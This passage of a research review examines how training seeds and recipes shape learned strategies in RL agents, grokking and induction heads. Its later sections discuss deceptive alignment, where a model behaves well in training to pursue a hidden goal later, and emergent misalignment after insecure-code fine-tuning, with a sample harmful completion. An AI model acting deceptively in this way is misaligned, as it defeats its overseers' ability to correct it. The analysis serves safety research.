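The seed set both the initial weights and the mazes that each agent trained on, so the experiments do not show which of the two caused these differences. Ramanauskas and Şimşek compare them to genes and environment. The crossed design described earlier, with separate seeds for weights and mazes, would separate their effects. It would be feasible at 40 minutes per agent, since 10 seeds for each would require 100 agents, the same number as one of their ordinary experiments.

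### Following a goal through training

All of these tests examined agents that had finished training. Shah and colleagues followed one agent while it was learning to chop trees, earning a reward for each one. Trees grew back faster when more were standing, so the best policy was to leave enough uncut. At first the agent moved at random, and there were usually about ten trees. As it got better at chopping, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Later it learned to leave the last three trees alone, and eventually it chopped heavily only when at least seven were standing.

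Until the trees ran out, the agent's experience was consistent with both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". When reward first peaked, its behavior fitted the wrong goal, chopping as fast as possible, and further training corrected it. As with in-context learning, which goal the behavior fits depends on when training stops. The published curves follow a single agent, so they don't show how the timing varies with the seed.

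In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach an object of a particular shape and color, then trained copies of them to reach a different one. They produced 298 agents, including some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects.

The first target continued to influence agents after they had trained on the second. If the two targets shared a feature, such as the color red, that feature became more important to the agent, and the new feature of the second target became less important than it would have been without the earlier training. Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a value. The value *v* of an object is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a target raises the values of its features until *v* reaches a fixed level *V*. If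 all features are equally easy to learn and each target has two, each feature rises by

(*V* − *v*)/2.

The table applies this formula with *V* = 4 and all values starting at zero.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Red cross | Red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

After both stages, the agent would still value the red cross above the red ring, its most recent training target. The ring ends with a value of 1, compared with 2 for the cross, because red already supplied half of the value that the second stage needed. In the model, the probability of choosing one object over another is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the difference in value, so the agent would choose the red cross about 73% of the time.

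In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The model predicted the preferences of agents trained in ways it had not been fitted to, including two-stage agents when Brown and Young fitted it only to one-stage agents. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the variation.

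Each agent had a single seed, so the study cannot measure how much the seed matters. But the model predicted agents' preferences from their training recipes alone, and it could not have predicted them well if the seed had determined most of them. The variation it failed to predict reflects both the seed's influence and the model's own errors.

Brown and Young also found that shape usually influenced their agents more than color, whereas the agent of Langosco and colleagues had seemed to seek color. The yellow-line results help reconcile these findings, because they show that an agent's apparent preference depends on the colors and backgrounds the experimenter chooses.

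### Whether a color preference is a goal

In ordinary language, an agent that goes to a green line because it uses the green channel does not necessarily have a different goal from one that uses the red channel. Both go to whatever resembles their target but recognize it differently. Shah and colleagues avoid this issue by defining goals only in terms of behavior. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well, even if it does not represent the goal internally or want to achieve it. By that standard, an agent that reaches the gem first in 80% of levels, in about four steps, has the goal of reaching the gem.

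Langosco and colleagues offer a stricter, statistical test. It compares how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing one of a list of possible goals with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed rule that reacts only to the square in front of it. They tried this on paths they had constructed to imitate different failures. The test gave a path to the wrong target a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and a path that imitated lost capability 7%. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

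Consistency between choices is another sign of a goal. Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to give every object a single score for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were correct about 90% of the time. Training hadn't required the agents to be this consistent about pairs they had never encountered. But an agent that simply preferred one color channel would also be consistent, so this result doesn't distinguish a goal from a habit of perception.

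Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their maze may not have been varied enough for agents to learn to generalize meaningfully, and that real images rarely contain such pure colors. They expect more complex agents to show a preference between color and shape that color channels alone do not explain. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that the seed can change what a capable agent does in a new situation, but weaker evidence that it can change an agent's goals in any richer sense.

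Even in CoinRun, it is hard to say what the goal is. The agents had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and the coin did not noticeably affect them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. If the actor had been seeking the place the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall or returned to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

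## Forecasting onset before a run and during it

A forecast can use the training recipe alone or add measurements from early in a particular run. A forecast from the recipe alone is the same for every seed, so at best it describes the distribution of onsets across seeds. If four seeds in ten learn a strategy, the best such forecast gives each seed a 40% chance. Predicting which four will learn it requires measurements from the runs themselves.

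### Batch size, context length and induction heads

The formula that Aoyama and colleagues derived for induction heads gives the number of weight updates *U* before the heads begin to form:

*U* ≈ 575,000/(*B*^0.369 × *C*^0.616).

*B* is the batch size, in sequences, and *C* is the context length, in tokens. Doubling the context length divides the number of updates before the heads form by about 1.5, and doubling the batch size divides it by about 1.3. Either change also doubles the tokens in each update, so the model needs more text in total.

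They fitted the formula to 35 models with between 50 million and 6.9 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because both token counts are the number of updates multiplied by the same batch size and context length. In a harder test, they fitted the formula to 28 models at a time and predicted onset in the other seven. These predictions explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in onset.

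The table compares the formula's predictions with the onsets observed in the six setups that they trained with three seeds. They report the observed onsets as logarithms, apparently to base 10, and the table converts these to numbers of updates.

| Batch size | Context length | Updates by the formula | Updates observed | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 | 15% |
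| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 | 16% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 | 7% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 | 2% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 5% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 800 | 810 | 8% |

The formula is off by a factor of up to 1.5, even though it was fitted using one of the three seeds in each setup. The seeds differ from each other by much less. But checkpoints were saved every 10 million tokens early in training and every 100 million later, and in all six setups that gap is larger than the standard deviation between seeds, so the true spread could be somewhat wider than the table suggests.

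The formula also applies only if induction heads form. They did not form in models trained with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, which Aoyama and colleagues left out of the fit. For a batch size of 16 and a context of 16 tokens, the formula gives an onset after about 10 million tokens, but the model trained with those settings had no induction heads after a billion tokens.

A second formula addresses whether they form. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text and varied two properties: the share *f* of tokens that had already appeared in the context, and the share *r* of those repeats that the same token followed as before. Induction heads formed when *r* was above roughly

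0.156 × *f*^(−0.378).

If 10% of tokens are repeats, about 37% of them must have the same successor. If only 1% are repeats, the figure is about 89%. The experiment used one model per combination, so it doesn't show how much the seed matters near this boundary.

### A scaling law for grokking time

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks without attention layers on modular addition and division, using 384 combinations of settings. The fitted law for the onset of generalization is

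*T* ∝ *H*^(−0.27) × *D*^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64),

where *H* is the network's width, *D* the share of possible questions in the training set, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. Doubling the training set makes generalization arrive about four times sooner, while doubling the width makes it only 1.2 times sooner.

Kataria tested a version of the law with extra terms for interactions between settings by leaving out every run with a particular value of one setting, refitting the law and predicting the missing runs. Depending on the setting, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and one in ten was off by more than a factor of 2.5 to 3.4. With a median error of a factor of 1.5, a forecast of 10,000 steps would mean roughly even odds that onset comes between 6,700 and 15,000 steps.

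Kataria also trained ten of the combinations with five seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds was typically 8% of the mean onset. The text gives a maximum of 18%, for a combination near the boundary between generalizing and not. However, the table of results includes one combination at 68%, where only four of the five seeds generalized. Those four took only 350 steps on average, so a difference of a few hundred steps produced a large percentage. Initialization accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variance in the logarithm of onset time.

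The law describes only the 297 runs that generalized. Another 59 completed runs had not done so by step 150,000. Kataria included these censored runs in a second model, which gives each recipe a whole onset distribution. The share of runs still without an onset at step *t* is

exp(−(*t*/*s*)^1.4),

where *s* depends on the recipe. If *s* is 100,000, the model predicts that 17% of runs will have no onset by step 150,000. It put pairs of runs in the right order about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its distributions are wide: one run in ten takes at least nine times as long as the fastest tenth. That spread includes the errors of the formula as well as the effect of the seed. The model also assumes that every run would generalize eventually, which the race between memorization and lookup shows is not always true.

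Neither version can be right at very high weight decay, since both predict that onset keeps getting earlier as weight decay increases. In Manir and Rupa (2026), *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, one type of network did best on modular addition with a weight decay of 0.001 but could not fit its training data at 0.002.

### The size of the weights

Weight decay also provides a way to forecast the delay during a run. With nothing else acting on the weights, each step would multiply them by 1 − ηλ, so the sum of their squares, *V*, would shrink by a factor of about e^(−2ηλ). Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, propose that a network generalizes when *V* first falls to a threshold *V*\*. The time between fitting the training data and generalizing is then

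delay ≈ ln(*V*₀/*V*\*)/(2κηλ).

Here *V*₀ is the value of *V* when the network first gets 99% of its training questions right. The factor κ corrects for AdamW, a common optimizer whose updates partly counteract the shrinkage.

Truong and colleagues estimated κ as 0.252 and *V*\* as 2,501 from ten runs with the same learning rate, weight decay and modulus. In their main transformer, *V*₀ was about 11,900, η was 0.001 and λ was 1, so the formula gives a delay of about 3,090 steps. Similar runs fitted the training data at around step 200 and generalized at around step 3,000.

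They then kept both constants fixed and predicted the delay in 26 runs with other learning rates and strengths of weight decay. The average error was 17.7%, though the delays varied by up to a factor of 41. Seeds alone produced a spread of about 20% in the original setup, so the formula could hardly have been more accurate. When the test also included multilayer perceptrons and other moduli, the error rose to 23.3%, and it was 67% for the smallest modulus. All the test runs had generalized, so the results don't show whether the formula can identify a run that will fail to generalize.

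Most of this accuracy comes from η and λ, which the developer knows before training starts. The measurement from the run, *V*₀, has a small effect because the formula uses only its logarithm. In the example above, a 20% larger *V*₀ lengthens the predicted delay by 12%. The shrinkage rate κ matters more, since halving it doubles the delay. Within a single recipe, κ typically varied by 14% between seeds, but over 13 seeds of the main recipe it varied by 32%. A forecast with a fixed κ misses this variation, but a developer could measure a run's own rate once *V* starts to fall and update the forecast.

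Shrinkage seems necessary in these networks, but it isn't enough. When Truong and colleagues held *V* constant or switched off weight decay after memorization, none of six runs generalized within 30,000 steps, while all three ordinary runs did. They then tried shrinking all the weights by 10% at once, which by the formula should have brought generalization forward by about 420 steps. In three runs, the median change was instead a delay of 80 steps, with a 95% interval from 353 steps earlier to 419 later. Their explanation is that the weights must also change direction, by about 47 degrees in this setup, which shrinking them all equally doesn't do.

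Other experiments give the threshold mixed support. Manir and Rupa found that five networks of equal width, each trained with a single seed, generalized at a similar average weight size, even though one took about seven times as long as another to generalize. Kataria examined 14 runs with different recipes and found that weight size at memorization barely correlated with onset time, but runs whose weights shrank faster generalized sooner.

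### Spectral entropy

The same group proposed a warning sign that depends on the network's internal vectors instead of its weights. In Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, a one-layer transformer represents each question as a vector of 128 numbers just before its output layer. At intervals during training, the researchers record these vectors for 512 training questions and calculate how their variance divides among 128 perpendicular directions. If *p*(*k*) is the share of the variance in direction *k*, the normalized spectral entropy is

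*E* = −Σ *p*(*k*) ln *p*(*k*)/ln 128.

It is 1 if all directions have equal variance and 0 if one direction has all of it. An entropy of 0.78 is what 44 equally used directions would give, and 0.609 corresponds to 19. Over ten seeds on addition modulo 97, the entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 when the network generalized. Truong and colleagues take 0.609 as the threshold and forecast the remaining time as

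steps left ≈ 245,000 × (*E* − 0.609)^1.65.

At an entropy of 0.70, this gives about 4,700 steps. The 95% interval for a single run extends about 6,000 steps either way, so the network could generalize immediately or need more than 10,000 further steps.

The paper also reports an average error of 4.1%, measured one step before generalization as a percentage of the whole onset time. With an average onset of 14,360 steps, the forecast would still be off by nearly 600 steps when only one step remained.

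On average, forecasts first came within 20% of the true onset about 12,000 steps in advance, though some could have done so by luck. In a repeat with five seeds, the onsets were 9,200, 11,300, 12,000, 12,300 and 26,500 steps. A constant forecast of 12,000 would have been within 20% for three of the five runs from the first step, although that number is easy to choose in hindsight. The entropy gap explained about half of the variation in the time remaining until onset, far more than the size of the weights did, but the comparison omitted the simplest predictor, the number of steps already taken.

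Some runs apparently generalized before their entropy reached the threshold, although Truong and colleagues say that it crossed the threshold first in every run. The threshold is the average entropy at generalization, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. In the five-seed repeat, three runs generalized at entropies of 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654. The paper's average warning of 1,020 steps refers to a different event, a fall in entropy of more than 0.05 within a short window.

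An intervention provides better evidence that the fall in entropy matters. During training, the researchers blended 10% of another question's vector into each question's vector, which kept the variance more spread out. With this blending, generalization came about 5,000 steps later on average. The researchers acknowledge that it could have disturbed training in other ways.

A fall in entropy does not guarantee generalization. In an MLP trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but accuracy on new questions stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. MLPs in the first-passage study and in Manir and Rupa's experiments did generalize on modular addition, so this is not a general limit of MLPs. Entropy measures how concentrated the variance is, and this network seems to have concentrated it in directions that did not help with the task.

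This group's two studies also differed in how the weights behaved: they shrank before generalization in the first-passage study, but grew and then levelled off in the entropy study. Both studies trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, with the same learning rate and weight decay. The entropy study used 20% of the possible questions for training instead of 40%, and trained in small batches instead of on all of them at once. The first-passage formula relies on the weights shrinking, so a developer could not have used it to forecast generalization in the entropy study.

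### Why the seed can seem unimportant

Kataria's finding that initialization explains 1% to 2% of the variance seems hard to square with the large seed effects in earlier sections. Part of the answer is that this percentage depends on which recipes are in the comparison. If *s* is the standard deviation of log onset time between seeds and *r* is the standard deviation between recipes, the seed's share of the variance is

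*s*²/(*s*² + *r*²).

Suppose *s* is 0.3, using natural logarithms. The middle 95% of seeds then cover a threefold range of onset times. If the recipes differ widely, with *r* = 2, the seed accounts for only 2% of the variance. If *r* = 0.3, the seed accounts for half, and for a developer with one recipe, it accounts for all the variance. Kataria's recipes differed widely, with delays ranging from 100 steps to more than 100,000.

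How a study treats failed runs also matters. Manir and Rupa trained a two-layer network on modular addition with five seeds. Four runs generalized, at steps 22,000, 28,000, 34,000 and 212,000, and the fifth had not generalized by step 400,000. Their mean delay of 72,000 steps leaves out the fifth run. They also trained a wider, four-layer network on the same task and training questions, with a higher learning rate and weaker weight decay. All five seeds then generalized between steps 42,000 and 56,000, so the seed had a much smaller effect in this setup.

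Studies with three or five seeds per recipe can also miss failures entirely, whereas Ootani used many more seeds, on recipes near a boundary. The results on induction heads differ for another reason. The heads' onset varies little between seeds, unlike the Pythia models' success on particular copying questions.

### Scoring a forecast that allows for failure

An average percentage error cannot score a run that has no onset. One solution is to forecast the probability of onset by each of several deadlines. At each deadline, the penalty is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the strategy has appeared and 0 if it hasn't. Averaging the penalties over the deadlines gives a simple form of the ranked probability score used in weather forecasting. If a run stops early without an onset, only the deadlines before it stopped count.

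Here are two invented forecasts for Manir and Rupa's two-layer network. Forecast A gives a 100% chance of onset by step 100,000, while forecast B gives a 20% chance that onset does not occur during training.

| Deadline | Forecast A | Forecast B | Runs with an onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 20% | 20% | 1 of 5 |
| 50,000 | 90% | 50% | 3 of 5 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 70% | 3 of 5 |
| 400,000 | 100% | 80% | 4 of 5 |

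For the run with an onset at 28,000, forecast A has penalties of 0.04, 0.01, 0 and 0, an average of about 0.013. The next table gives the averages for all five runs. Lower averages are better.

| Onset of the run | Penalty for A | Penalty for B |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 0.163 | 0.255 |
| 28,000 | 0.013 | 0.105 |
| 34,000 | 0.013 | 0.105 |
| 212,000 | 0.463 | 0.205 |
| None by 400,000 | 0.713 | 0.355 |
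| Mean of all five | 0.273 | 0.205 |
| Mean without the failed run | 0.163 | 0.168 |

Forecast B is better over all five runs. Forecast A does worse than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25. If we leave out the failed run, as many studies do, forecast A is slightly better. Five runs are too few to rank real forecasting methods, but the same reversal can happen with any number of runs if enough of them fail.

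The score also separates what the recipe can tell us from what the run can add. If a share *q* of seeds have an onset by some deadline, a forecast that gives every seed the probability *p* has an average penalty of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is zero if the forecaster knows the onset distribution exactly. The second remains no matter how much the forecaster knows about the recipe. It is largest, at 0.25, when half the seeds succeed, and almost disappears when nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. Measurements from a run are useful to the extent that they reduce this second term.

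### Warning signs and known mechanisms

Researchers already knew which strategy to expect when they identified each of these warning signs. Aoyama and colleagues could measure the onset of induction heads because earlier work had established where such a head attends. The thresholds for weight size and entropy came from runs that had already generalized. The entropy threshold also changes with the task. When Truong and colleagues trained networks to combine reorderings of five objects, the average entropy at generalization was 0.655 instead of 0.609, and their test for a sudden fall gave advance warning of generalization in only five of ten runs.

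Entropy is the most general of these measures because calculating it doesn't require knowing how the network solves its task. But it gave a false alarm in the MLP that never generalized, and Truong and colleagues could explain the failure only with a second measure that does require this knowledge. The second measures how closely the network's main directions of variance match the waves used in the rotation method for modular addition. The match was about 0.05 in the MLP and about 0.6 in the transformers that generalized.

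## Can a dangerous disposition be forecast from the recipe alone?

For a skill such as copying, a developer can accept a forecast that gives every seed the same probability, and then test the finished network. Testing for a disposition to deceive users or seek power is harder, because the network may show it only in situations that no test includes. A reliable forecast from the recipe would therefore be valuable, but a simple argument suggests that none exists:

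1. A training recipe does not determine a single network. It determines a probability distribution over networks.
2. For some strategies, this distribution gives real weight to more than one outcome.
3. Dangerous dispositions are of this kind, because training may not distinguish them from harmless ones.
4. Developers cannot repeat a frontier run (the training of one of the most advanced models) often enough to measure the distribution.

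Therefore, the recipe alone does not settle which disposition a particular network has.

Suppose 40% of a recipe's training runs end with the dangerous disposition. Even a developer who knows that share exactly can't tell from the recipe whether a particular run will end that way, so the conclusion doesn't need the premise about repeated runs. The premise adds the separate problem that the developer doesn't know the share. The argument fails if the share is 0%, 100% or so close to either that the difference doesn't matter.

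The least controversial claim is that a recipe determines a distribution. But if developers change the data or settings partway through a run because of what they observe, the recipe has to include the rule for making those changes, and the developers may not have one.

### Uniformity in larger models

One objection is that the seed matters less in larger models. The largest Pythia model solved the main copying prompt with all ten seeds, while some runs of smaller models failed. Runs can also share a temporary weakness. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a stage of training when language models do worse than chance because they prefer a name that the text has repeated to the correct one. The paper tested nine Pythia runs with 160 million weights, which differed in their seed, data order or initial weights. All nine went through this stage, and their lowest accuracy was between 15%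 and 36%.

These results concern skills and habits that affect the training loss. A larger model has more ways to reach the solution with the lower loss, so it makes sense that more of its runs do. When two solutions have the same loss, nothing similar makes runs settle on the same one. In the earlier grammar experiments, the larger networks followed a rule more consistently than the smaller ones, but they did not all follow the same rule.

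There is little evidence about how dispositions vary among large models with different pretraining seeds. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights each, but compared them on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) is more relevant, and notes that no earlier work had compared how models refuse harmful requests across training runs that used the same data recipe. It is therefore reasonable to expect larger models to differ less in their skills from seed to seed, but whether this also holds for dispositions is untested.

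### Equal training scores and deceptive alignment

Even when training rewards two dispositions equally, the seed does not always determine which one a network learns. In CoinRun, going right and going to the coin earned the same reward in every training level, yet the agents consistently went right. Similarly, Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, says that image classifiers always learn to use color when color and shape both identify the correct class in training. The *inductive biases* of training, its tendencies to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, can be strong enough that every seed leads to the same solution.

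*You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that a preference for simple solutions can itself be dangerous. According to the theory it draws on, learning can favor a simple solution over a more accurate but complicated one. Human values are complicated, so many datasets may lead to simpler, dangerous alternatives. If this preference were strong, every run would end badly, and a developer could forecast the outcome from the recipe.

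Hubinger's talk is about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training to appear aligned so that it can later pursue a different goal. Such a model would behave the same in training as a sincerely aligned one. He compares the two under two assumptions about path dependence, which is how much the final network depends on the route training took. If path dependence is high, similar runs can end in very different models, while if it is low, they reach essentially the same solution whatever happens early on.

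Hubinger cited the BERT experiments and the large differences between runs in reinforcement learning as evidence for high path dependence. As evidence for low path dependence, he cited grokking, because the networks end up with an exact algorithm whatever happened earlier, and work by Mingard and colleagues. They found that the probability of training reaching a particular solution was similar to the probability of getting it by randomly sampling weights that fit the data. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both possible.

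Neither piece of evidence for low path dependence shows that different runs reach the same solution. Grokking runs don't all reach the algorithm before training ends, and Lin and Wang found that small early disturbances could lead to a different solution. *Same features, different encodings* (2025), a conference abstract, treats grokking and steady learning as two paths whose results researchers can compare on the same task. Mingard and colleagues compare training to drawing weights at random, which is an extreme case of an outcome that depends on chance. If training resembles such a draw, the route may not matter, but two draws can still give different networks.

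The follow-up post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* distinguishes how well another run's result predicts a run's final model from how well the run's own state halfway through training predicts it. The post leaves open whether more consistency of one kind tends to mean less of the other. The table shows what a developer could use for each kind of prediction.

| | Early properties usually last | Later training often replaces them |
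|---|---|---|
| Runs end alike | Other runs and early checks | Other runs |
| Runs end differently | Early checks of the same run | Checks late in the same run |

In-context learning that fades belongs in the right-hand column, because an early check finds a strategy that the final network may lack. A run that commits early to one of two lasting strategies belongs in the lower left. A commenter on the post argues that path dependence probably varies between training processes, so the question of whether machine learning as a whole has high or low path dependence is too coarse. The commenter also notes that low path dependence is hard to prove, because one must show that two models behave alike on essentially all inputs.

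### Two routes to the same prediction

Hubinger concludes that training favors deception whether path dependence is high or low. For the low case, his argument relies on simplicity. All the models he compares need to understand the world and to plan. A sincerely aligned model also has to store either a full description of what its developers want or a reliable way to find it. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and work out during use what its developers want to see. Its advantage in simplicity grows as the intended goal becomes more complicated.

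The size of this advantage is debatable, because the deceptive model must also locate the training objective within its knowledge of the world to imitate a model that shares that objective. Hubinger answers that the model can do this through ordinary planning, so its weights don't need to store a separate procedure for it. But this planning takes computation, and he agrees that a preference for fast solutions would count against deception. He doubts that this preference is strong enough, because the smallest translation models that could fit their training data did worst on new sentences. He takes this as a sign that the simplest solutions, rather than the fastest, generalize best.

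Hubinger expresses in bits how strongly training favors deception. Ten bits correspond to odds of 1,024 to 1. If those odds applied across seeds, about one run in 1,000 would avoid deception, and he suggests that a modest change to training might then be enough to prevent it. At 10,000 bits, no number of new seeds would help. He doesn't claim to know which figure is closer to the truth. At either one, a forecaster who knew the odds could predict deception from the recipe with near certainty. Path dependence this low would therefore refute the argument about seeds, but it wouldn't make the recipe any safer.

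With high path dependence, the outcome depends on what the model learns first. For example, an agent trained to collect gold coins may at first have only a rough version of this goal, such as going for anything round and gold. As training continues, its goal can become more accurate, and it can develop *situational awareness*, meaning it understands that it is a model in training and how that training works. If the goal becomes accurate first, deception brings no extra reward, and the agent stays aligned. If awareness comes first, the agent understands what its trainers want while its own goal is still rough, and training can raise its reward by closing this gap.

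Hubinger sees two ways for training to close the gap. It can make the agent aim directly at whatever its trainers want, but the agent then has to identify this target correctly in every situation. Or it can leave the flawed goal alone and extend it into the future. An agent that wants round gold things forever has a reason to please its trainers now, so that they don't change its goal before it is free to pursue it. Hubinger considers the second route shorter.

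In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith examines whether training could reach a deceptive model gradually. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, changes weights in small steps, each of which has to raise the reward. A model that cares about coins for slightly longer than one episode may earn no extra reward, even if one that cares about them forever would. If so, SGD has no gradient to follow towards the deceptive model. Reaching it is harder still if the model can't yet plan a deception, because training has to build that ability too. Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection but can't rule out a gradual path in a network with so many weights.

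He also considers which goals are nearest to the model's current one. Many long-term goals could motivate deception, so one of them may be close. But earlier training has already pushed the model towards the intended goal, so that goal may be just as close. If an agent wants round gold things, learning to exclude those that aren't coins might be a smaller change than learning to care about the distant future.

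The table summarizes how the order of development matters in the two accounts.

| What develops first | What follows |
|---|---|
| An accurate goal, then awareness | Deception brings no extra reward, so the goal stays accurate |
| Awareness, while the goal is short-term and flawed | Training may correct the goal or extend it into the future |
| A flawed long-term goal, then awareness | Training can still remove the goal before awareness arrives; afterwards the goal may motivate deception |
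| Awareness, then a flawed long-term goal | The goal may motivate deception at once |

Hubinger expects awareness to come before an accurate goal whenever the intended goal is complicated, because a roughly correct goal earns most of the reward, while a better understanding of the world keeps increasing it. Developers also usually do most of the training on text prediction, which teaches a model about the world, before they train it to do what people want. Carlsmith agrees that a model trained on text may be close to awareness when the later training begins. That would leave developers little time to correct its goals with adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to expose its mistakes) while it still makes those mistakes openly. Wheaton disagrees with Hubinger in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, arguing that deception requires four properties, including goal-directed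 behavior, and that a model trained with human feedback is very unlikely to become deceptive.

This argument concerns a typical run, but the seed could change the order if the two onset times are close. Suppose the median run acquires an accurate goal at step 80,000 and awareness at step 100,000, and each onset has a standard deviation of about 20% across seeds. If the two vary independently, awareness comes first in roughly 21% of runs. With standard deviations of only 5%, it comes first in about 0.1%. The standard deviations for induction heads ranged from 2% to 16%, so both cases are plausible for some skills. The numbers in this example are invented, though, and a seed that delays one development may also delay the other, which would make the order more stable.

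### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

Deceptive alignment is hard to measure, but researchers can already compare seeds on *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow task starts to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues first reported it in OpenAI's GPT-4o. After they fine-tuned the model to write insecure code, it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

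In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two seeds for each model. They then had each fine-tuned version complete 240 neutral sentence beginnings three times. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", one model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the version trained on insecure code scored, with an asterisk marking statistically significant differences.

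| Model | Weights | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Seven other models | 4 to 120 billion | not significant | not significant |

Only two of the 12 models showed the effect with both seeds, and three showed it with one. (The paper's text gives six unaffected models, but its table lists seven.) In the three mixed results, the difference between seeds was one of degree, rather than one seed producing a misaligned model and the other not. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base scored 1.34 points lower with seed 100, which did not count as significant, while Qwen3-235B scored 1.02 points lower with the same seed, which did. Some of the disagreement between seeds therefore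 comes from how precisely the scores were measured.

Seed 200 also had the larger effect in all five of these models. This could be a coincidence, since if the models were independent, the same seed would have the larger effect in all five about one time in 16. The seed may also have set the same order of training examples for every model, and that order may have mattered.

Two seeds are too few to estimate reliably how often one model would become misaligned. If neither run is affected, the true rate could still be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level, and if both are affected, it could be as low as 22%. The comparison between models is more informative. Among models with more than 200 billion weights, 5 of 6 runs were affected, compared with 2 of 18 among the smaller ones. The choice of starting model changed the odds a great deal, and the seed may have determined some of the outcomes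 for models with intermediate odds.

Misalignment also appeared at different times with different seeds. Qwen3-235B stayed aligned through step 24 of 40 with seed 100, but only through step 12 with seed 200. A developer who stopped both runs at step 20 would probably have got one aligned model and one misaligned one. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early, because models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared.

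Even the order of learning could depend on the seed. With seed 100, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base learned the whole coding task before its truthfulness declined, as measured by TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. With seed 200, its truthfulness had declined by step 3, when it had learned only 6% of the task. The two seeds of Llama-3.1-70B differed in the same way. The timing arguments about deceptive alignment require this kind of variation, although they concern a different pair of developments.

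When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned, so the training data can evidently determine the outcome. But this result partly reflects the test, because several of its categories concern harm and human safety, which reckless medical advice also involves.

### Other recipes and other measures

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more affected (a correlation of 0.67). Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Both results may be correct, because the largest model in the second study had 70 billion weights and the correlation in the first came mainly from models above 200 billion. Models of similar size also differed greatly in the second study. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible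 behavior), a model with 14 billion weights averaged 0.57 and one with 27 billion averaged 0.001.

Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behavior separately and found that a single misalignment rate can miss some of them. Their models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions most studies use, but discriminated more than before that training. So a run that looks unaffected may have changed in ways the test doesn't cover. They used one seed for each combination of model and dataset, and acknowledge that their error margins leave out the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeated fine-tuning with different seeds produced roughly twice as much variation as the usual error bar suggests.

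If emergent misalignment depended on which of several solutions a model learned, training the model differently might lead it to a different one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such alternatives in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had learned the financial data at least as well as the other but remained better aligned. The differences in alignment were small and shrank with more test questions, so they seem to have been mostly noise. How well a run had learned the data largely determined how misaligned it became.

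This is evidence against strong path dependence for this model and dataset. Other seeds or data might still lead to different outcomes, since changing the schedule is only one way to change the path training takes. Lower training loss was also associated with more misalignment, so two runs of the same recipe could differ if one learned faster than the other.

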